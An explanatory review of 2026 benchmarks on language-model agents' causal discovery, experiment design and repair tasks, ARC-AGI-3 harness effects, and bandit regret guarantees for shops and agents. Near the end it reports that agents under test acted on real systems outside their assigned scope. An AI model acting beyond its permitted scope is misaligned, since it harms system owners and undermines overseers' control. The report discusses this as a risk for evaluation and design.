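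Yang and colleagues conclude that many agents stop too soon. With four or five variables, agents left about half of their permitted experiments unused. Successful agents did this too, so the unused experiments alone don't explain the failures. Stronger evidence is that failed runs tended to end with an equation that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

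*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) compares two language models with a classical method at recovering hidden causal graphs of four to seven variables. The agent gets 15 to 50 observations and can then fix one variable at a time, up to two times more often than the minimum needed to direct every arrow. The classical method first runs PC, a standard algorithm that uses independence between variables to infer arrows. It then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected connections.

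| Method | Claimed arrows that were right | True arrows found | F1 | Errors per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |

Deb and colleagues conclude that the language models over-committed, drawing arrows that their evidence didn't support, while PC left doubtful edges undirected. The error counts support this, because both language models made more errors than an agent that submitted an empty graph would have made. That agent would have made about 6.8 errors on average, one for each arrow in the true graph.

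Interventions didn't reliably help. Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 36.1% when it could only observe and 31.7% when it could also intervene. With statistical tests as tools, both models intervened less, predicted fewer arrows, and had lower F1 scores. The evidence is limited because there were only eight graphs at each of six levels of difficulty and one prompt design per model, and the graphs were so dense that random guessing did fairly well. Deb and colleagues present the results as an audit of the benchmark and plan to recalibrate it.

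### Repairs and A/B tests

In October, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) published a harder test in *ACED*. A simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls. Some act on the cause, some only relieve symptoms, and others do nothing or cause harm. The agent sees a reported outcome, but Chen and colleagues score its repair by a true objective that it never sees. A repair passes if it brings at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair found by a computer search. For full success, the agent's account of the causes must also be mostly right.

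GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model succeeded in less than 4%. Results varied a lot between runs. For example, Sol succeeded in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same 54 worlds in three runs.

The simulator can score every combination of controls an agent tries, which shows where each investigation stopped. In its first run, Astra tested a relevant control in isolation in 94% of worlds but tried a working repair in only half. Its attempts often lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control in isolation in only 59% of worlds. Across all agents, those that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those where a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

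Agents did much better when someone else chose the question. In a companion test where Chen and colleagues asked about specific causal effects and probabilities, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on the whole companion suite, but it almost never repaired a failing system.

The fourth study, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and ran 13 models through 3,802 simulated A/B tests. In each test, the agent assigns one set of values to half of a sample and a different set to the other half. It has to find the variables that directly affect an outcome, and every observation and experiment uses up part of a budget. The budget is generous enough that a standard statistical procedure, which tests each candidate while holding the others fixed, found exactly the right variables in 299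 of 300 trials.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually interpret tests that held the other variables fixed, but it rarely ran them. When Liu and colleagues supplied results from such tests, it found the right variables in 14 of 15 cases, compared with nine when the supplied tests let the other variables respond. When it had to design its own experiments, a budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%. With the larger budget, it no longer left candidates untested, but it held the other variables fixed in only 15% of runs, and most of its remaining errors came from tests without this control.

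Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors to experimental design rather than to interpretation. Their counting method raises this share. It treats a variable as untested if the agent judges it from observations alone, even though observations can suffice in these worlds because there are no hidden common causes. Poor design can also hide poor interpretation, since an agent that never runs a proper test cannot misread one.

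Two changes improved the designs without changing the model. Limiting the number of samples per experiment raised exact recovery from 21% to 64%. Adding a five-step procedure to the prompt led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, and they then found the right variables in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without being told to and succeeded every time.

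### Comparing the diagnoses

Over-commitment, premature stopping and poor design may be three descriptions of the same behaviour. Suppose an agent raises the temperature of a tank, sees the yield rise and concludes that temperature directly affects yield, when it actually does so only through acidity. The agent claimed a causal arrow that doesn't exist, stopped too early and ran an experiment that didn't hold acidity fixed. Which of these errors a study reports depends largely on whether it scores arrows, tracks unused experiments or classifies tests.

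The remedies differ, however. Checking a hypothesis against the data helps only if the data contradict it. The agent's temperature hypothesis fits everything it has seen, as the belief in the morning ritual did, so it would pass the check. A larger budget helps if the agent uses it to run a different kind of test. Opus 5.5's success rate in the repair worlds was 13 percentage points higher with 30 experiments than with 15, but Sonnet 4.6 used its much larger budget mainly to repeat the same kind of test on more variables.

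None of the four studies measures regret as the theorems define it. Each experiment uses part of a budget, but the agent isn't penalized when an experiment makes the crop fail. The scores therefore resemble simple regret, which measures only the quality of the final recommendation. They don't show whether an agent would keep its losses low while it learned.

Three of the studies also score whether the agent identifies the causal graph or the direct causes, which it may not need to know to earn reward. Chen and colleagues score both the repair and the explanation. Among models that repaired more than 10% of the systems, the rate of success on both was 10 to 22 percentage points lower than the rate of working repairs, so the agents often found an action that worked without correctly identifying why.

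GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are no longer among the strongest models, so the results from May and September are weak evidence about the best current agents. GPT-6 Astra also has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in the late November rankings in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model performance. None of the four studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon.

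### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Agents improved very quickly in 2026 at exploring unfamiliar environments on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to act to find out what each control does and what the goal is. People can solve every game.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines which earlier information remains available to it. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness in September.

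With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of leaving the model to rely on its notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing this score with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW itself had published. Changing only these two memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

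Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% using the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests because the developer is reporting on its own product.

Astra also explored efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels in a run with the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. If a button moves a block to the left, the agent doesn't need hundreds of trials to distinguish the effect from chance. In the repair worlds, by contrast, the data are noisy, a selection process may have filtered the records, and the visible outcome may not be the one that matters.

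This difference can explain why the same model scored nearly perfectly on the games but succeeded in fewer than half of the repairs. But noise alone doesn't make Astra fail, since it found every set of direct causes in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Many models in 2026 designed experiments poorly, though the best ones had at least partly overcome this weakness.

### Where the learning happens

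The harness has such a large effect because the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during these tests. Anything a model learns about a game has to be in its context, the text and stored reasoning it can currently draw on. In the repair worlds, the agent normally sees only its last result and its own notes, though it can also run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history instead, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%. The same change had no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate.

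A learning guarantee could apply to a language-model agent in three places, with different consequences.

During training, a developer can let the model try actions in simulated tasks and adjust its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The developer defines the reward, can restart a task after a failure and can run a very large number of attempts. These conditions resemble those of the regret bounds for tasks that restart, but the bounds cover particular algorithms, not the training of large neural networks in general. Losses in a simulator harm nobody, so regret matters less there than the quality of the final policy. A model that performs well in its training tasks may also do badly when the causes of success are different, as a sailor who has learned to trust a barometer may misjudge the weather after it jams.

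A deployed agent learns only within its context. No theorem guarantees that the text it generates will balance exploration against reward, and it may mistake its own earlier choices for evidence. It may also have to relearn the same things if each session starts with an empty context. Suppose an agent loses 20 units of reward while learning how a company's software works, then makes no more mistakes. In a single endless session, its regret would never exceed 20. If it starts each session with an empty context, its regret reaches 20,000 after 1,000 sessions and keeps growing linearly with the number of sessions. Notes from earlier sessions would prevent this if they were accurate and the agent read them.

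A developer can also put the bandit algorithm in a scaffold, the ordinary software that runs around the model. The scaffold might keep a list of eight prompts, use UCB to pick one for each task, and record whether the model succeeded. The standard guarantee then applies to the choice of prompt if the mix of tasks stays the same and the scaffold can detect success.

Suppose the best prompt succeeds 10 percentage points more often than each of the others. By the rough calculation used earlier for UCB, the scaffold tries each inferior prompt about 200 × ln T times in T tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, that is about 2,300 trials for each of the seven, or 16,000 in total, and about 1,600 fewer successes than if it had always used the best prompt. This loss is modest for a service that handles 100,000 requests a day, but a company with 50 tasks a week would need more than 38 years to get through that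 many tasks.

The guarantee also measures the scaffold only against the best prompt on its list, so if all eight prompts lead the model to delete the same important file, the scaffold's regret is zero.

Simple programs can nevertheless be good at choosing experiments. In the repair worlds, Chen and colleagues evaluated a script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them. It found a working repair in about 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. The script had some advantages, since it could request controls by identifier and kept all its data in memory. It explained the causes poorly, and it also failed on the systems that the language models couldn't solve. It also started with a complete list of controls, which an agent outside a benchmark may have to draw up for itself.

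### Recommendation and advertising

The theorems' assumptions fit best where software makes the same small decision very often, as when an online shop adjusts its product page. Shahverdikondori and colleagues name recommendation systems and A/B tests among the usual applications of bandit methods. The assumptions fit far less well for a general-purpose agent working on a company's computers.

| Assumption | Online shop | General-purpose agent |
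|---|---|---|
| Known variables | The shop defines the settings of the page | The agent has to work out what might matter |
| Observed reward | Clicks and purchases are recorded quickly | Success may be unclear or become visible much later |
| Fixed environment | Customers behave similarly from day to day | Tasks differ, and people respond to what the agent does |
| Resets | The next customer can see a different page | A sent message or a deleted file may be final |
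| Enough rounds | Thousands or millions of visits | Perhaps a few dozen attempts at one task |

The shop's own program also chooses the page, so the shop can measure causal effects without knowing the causal graph.

It needs a lot of visits to do so. Suppose that 2% of visitors buy something and a better page would raise this to 2.2%. The rule of thumb that Liu and colleagues use for sample sizes is 16 × variance / difference² for each version, which gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here that is

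16 × 0.0206 / 0.002² ≈ 82,000 visitors per version.

A large shop might have that many in a day. Searching for the causes of a purchase takes more data. Konobeev and colleagues' bound on the amount needed includes a factor of one over the square of the minimum effect on the reward. For a minimum effect of 0.002, this factor alone is 250,000, and the shop can't be sure in advance that every relevant effect is at least that large.

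The other assumptions can fail even for the shop. It records purchases, but it may care about whether customers are satisfied a year later. Suppose both outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. One layout raises the purchase score to 0.7 by pushing people into purchases they regret, and leaves satisfaction at 0.5. Another layout raises both to 0.6. UCB settles on the first layout, and more data strengthens the evidence for that choice. Its regret is sublinear when measured by purchases, but it loses 0.1 per visitor in satisfaction compared with the second layout.

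The shop's environment also changes as customers get used to a design, prices rise before a holiday, and competitors copy what works. A guarantee for one fixed environment covers the shop only while such changes are small. A recommendation can even change the person who receives it. If a video service causes a viewer to lose interest in a topic, the viewer's next visit starts from a different state.

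### Twenty settings, three of which matter

How many settings the shop can change at once has a large effect on how fast it can learn. Suppose the page has 20 on/off settings, of which exactly three directly affect purchases. The shop knows that there are three but not which ones. Their effects may depend on each other in any way, and there are no hidden common causes. The 20 settings can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different pages, but the earlier upper bound on regret depends on a much smaller effective number of actions,

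2³ × C(20,3) / C(m,3),

where m is the number of settings the shop changes at once and C(20,3) = 1,140 is the number of ways to pick three settings from 20. If the shop sets all 20 at once, the effective number is 8. If it sets three at a time, the number is 9,120.

If the shop sets all 20 at once, the sampling method described earlier compares only 8 × ln 1,000 ≈ 56 random pages for a million visitors. If the shop sets three at a time, the 9,120 effective actions are all the possible ways to set three of the 20, so sampling doesn't reduce the number of actions to compare.

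Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the bound on average regret per visitor after T visitors is the square root of the ratio of the effective number to T. The bound falls to 0.01 when T is 10,000 times the effective number.

| Settings changed at once | Effective number of actions | Visitors until the bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 76 | 760,000 |
| 5 | 912 | 9.1 million |
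| 3 | 9,120 | 91.2 million |

These figures are more useful for comparing the rows than for predicting a real experiment. If 2% of visitors buy something, a loss of 0.01 would be half of all purchases, and lowering the bound to 0.001 takes 100 times as many visitors in each row. The bounds may also overstate the difficulty of changing three settings at a time, since the matching lower bound corresponds to 1,140 effective actions instead of 9,120. That is still about 140 times as many as when the shop sets everything.

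If the shop sets all 20 settings independently at random, none of them can affect purchases by changing another, so comparing "on" with "off" for each setting measures its direct effect even though the others aren't held fixed. Each visitor also counts in every comparison, so about 164,000 visitors are enough to compare the two values of every setting with the precision calculated above, whereas 20 separate tests would need about 3.3 million. These comparisons would miss a setting that raises purchases in some combinations and lowers them equally in others. The sampling method would still find the best combination, because it compares whole pages.

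The advantage shrinks as more settings affect purchases. If ten of the 20 do, setting all 20 at once leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 effective actions, and if all 20 do, it leaves more than a million. Random pages can also be dangerous, because no designer has looked at most of the combinations, and one might hide the total price or charge customers twice. A shop that changes three settings at a time learns more slowly, but its staff can more easily check each page before a customer sees it.

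### Agents with open-ended tasks

Suppose a company asks a general-purpose agent to find out why it is losing customers, without giving it a list of settings to test. The cause might be the web page, a delivery firm, a competitor's offer or an error in the billing software. If the agent draws up its own list and runs a bandit algorithm on it, the algorithm's regret bound covers only the actions on that list. The benchmarks don't test how well an agent draws up such a list, because their designers tell it which variables exist and which ones it can change.

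The agent also has few attempts. In the repair worlds, UCB would need about 25 rounds to try every control once at a single dose, but the agents had only 15 experiments. With so few trials, an agent has to rely on what it already knows about similar systems. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's role at random, which made that knowledge unreliable, so their results may understate how well a model would do with a familiar system. The results may also overstate it, because real systems change over time and have measurement errors that the simulated ones lack.

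The environment may change even when the task stays the same. If the agent offers discounts to customers who threaten to leave, more customers may learn to threaten. If the company replaces the agent's language model, the agent's records of which approach worked best will describe the old model's choices. A scaffold can reduce the harm by giving recent results more weight, but it then has fewer results to base each estimate on.

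Resets are often the hardest assumption to meet. A developer can let an agent practise on a copy of the company's software and restore the copy after every mistake, but this works only if the agent's actions stay within the copy. Developers can't assume they will. In 2026, agents under test acted on real systems outside their assigned scope, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation prompted by one such incident.

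An agent that can run programs or use the internet has many actions that its developer never listed, so a proof that it can recover from every listed action doesn't cover everything it can do. Asking a person for help before unfamiliar actions would lower the risk, but the guarantees for this approach hold only if the agent recognises what is unfamiliar. A command that has only affected a test copy of a system may look familiar when the agent is connected to the real one.
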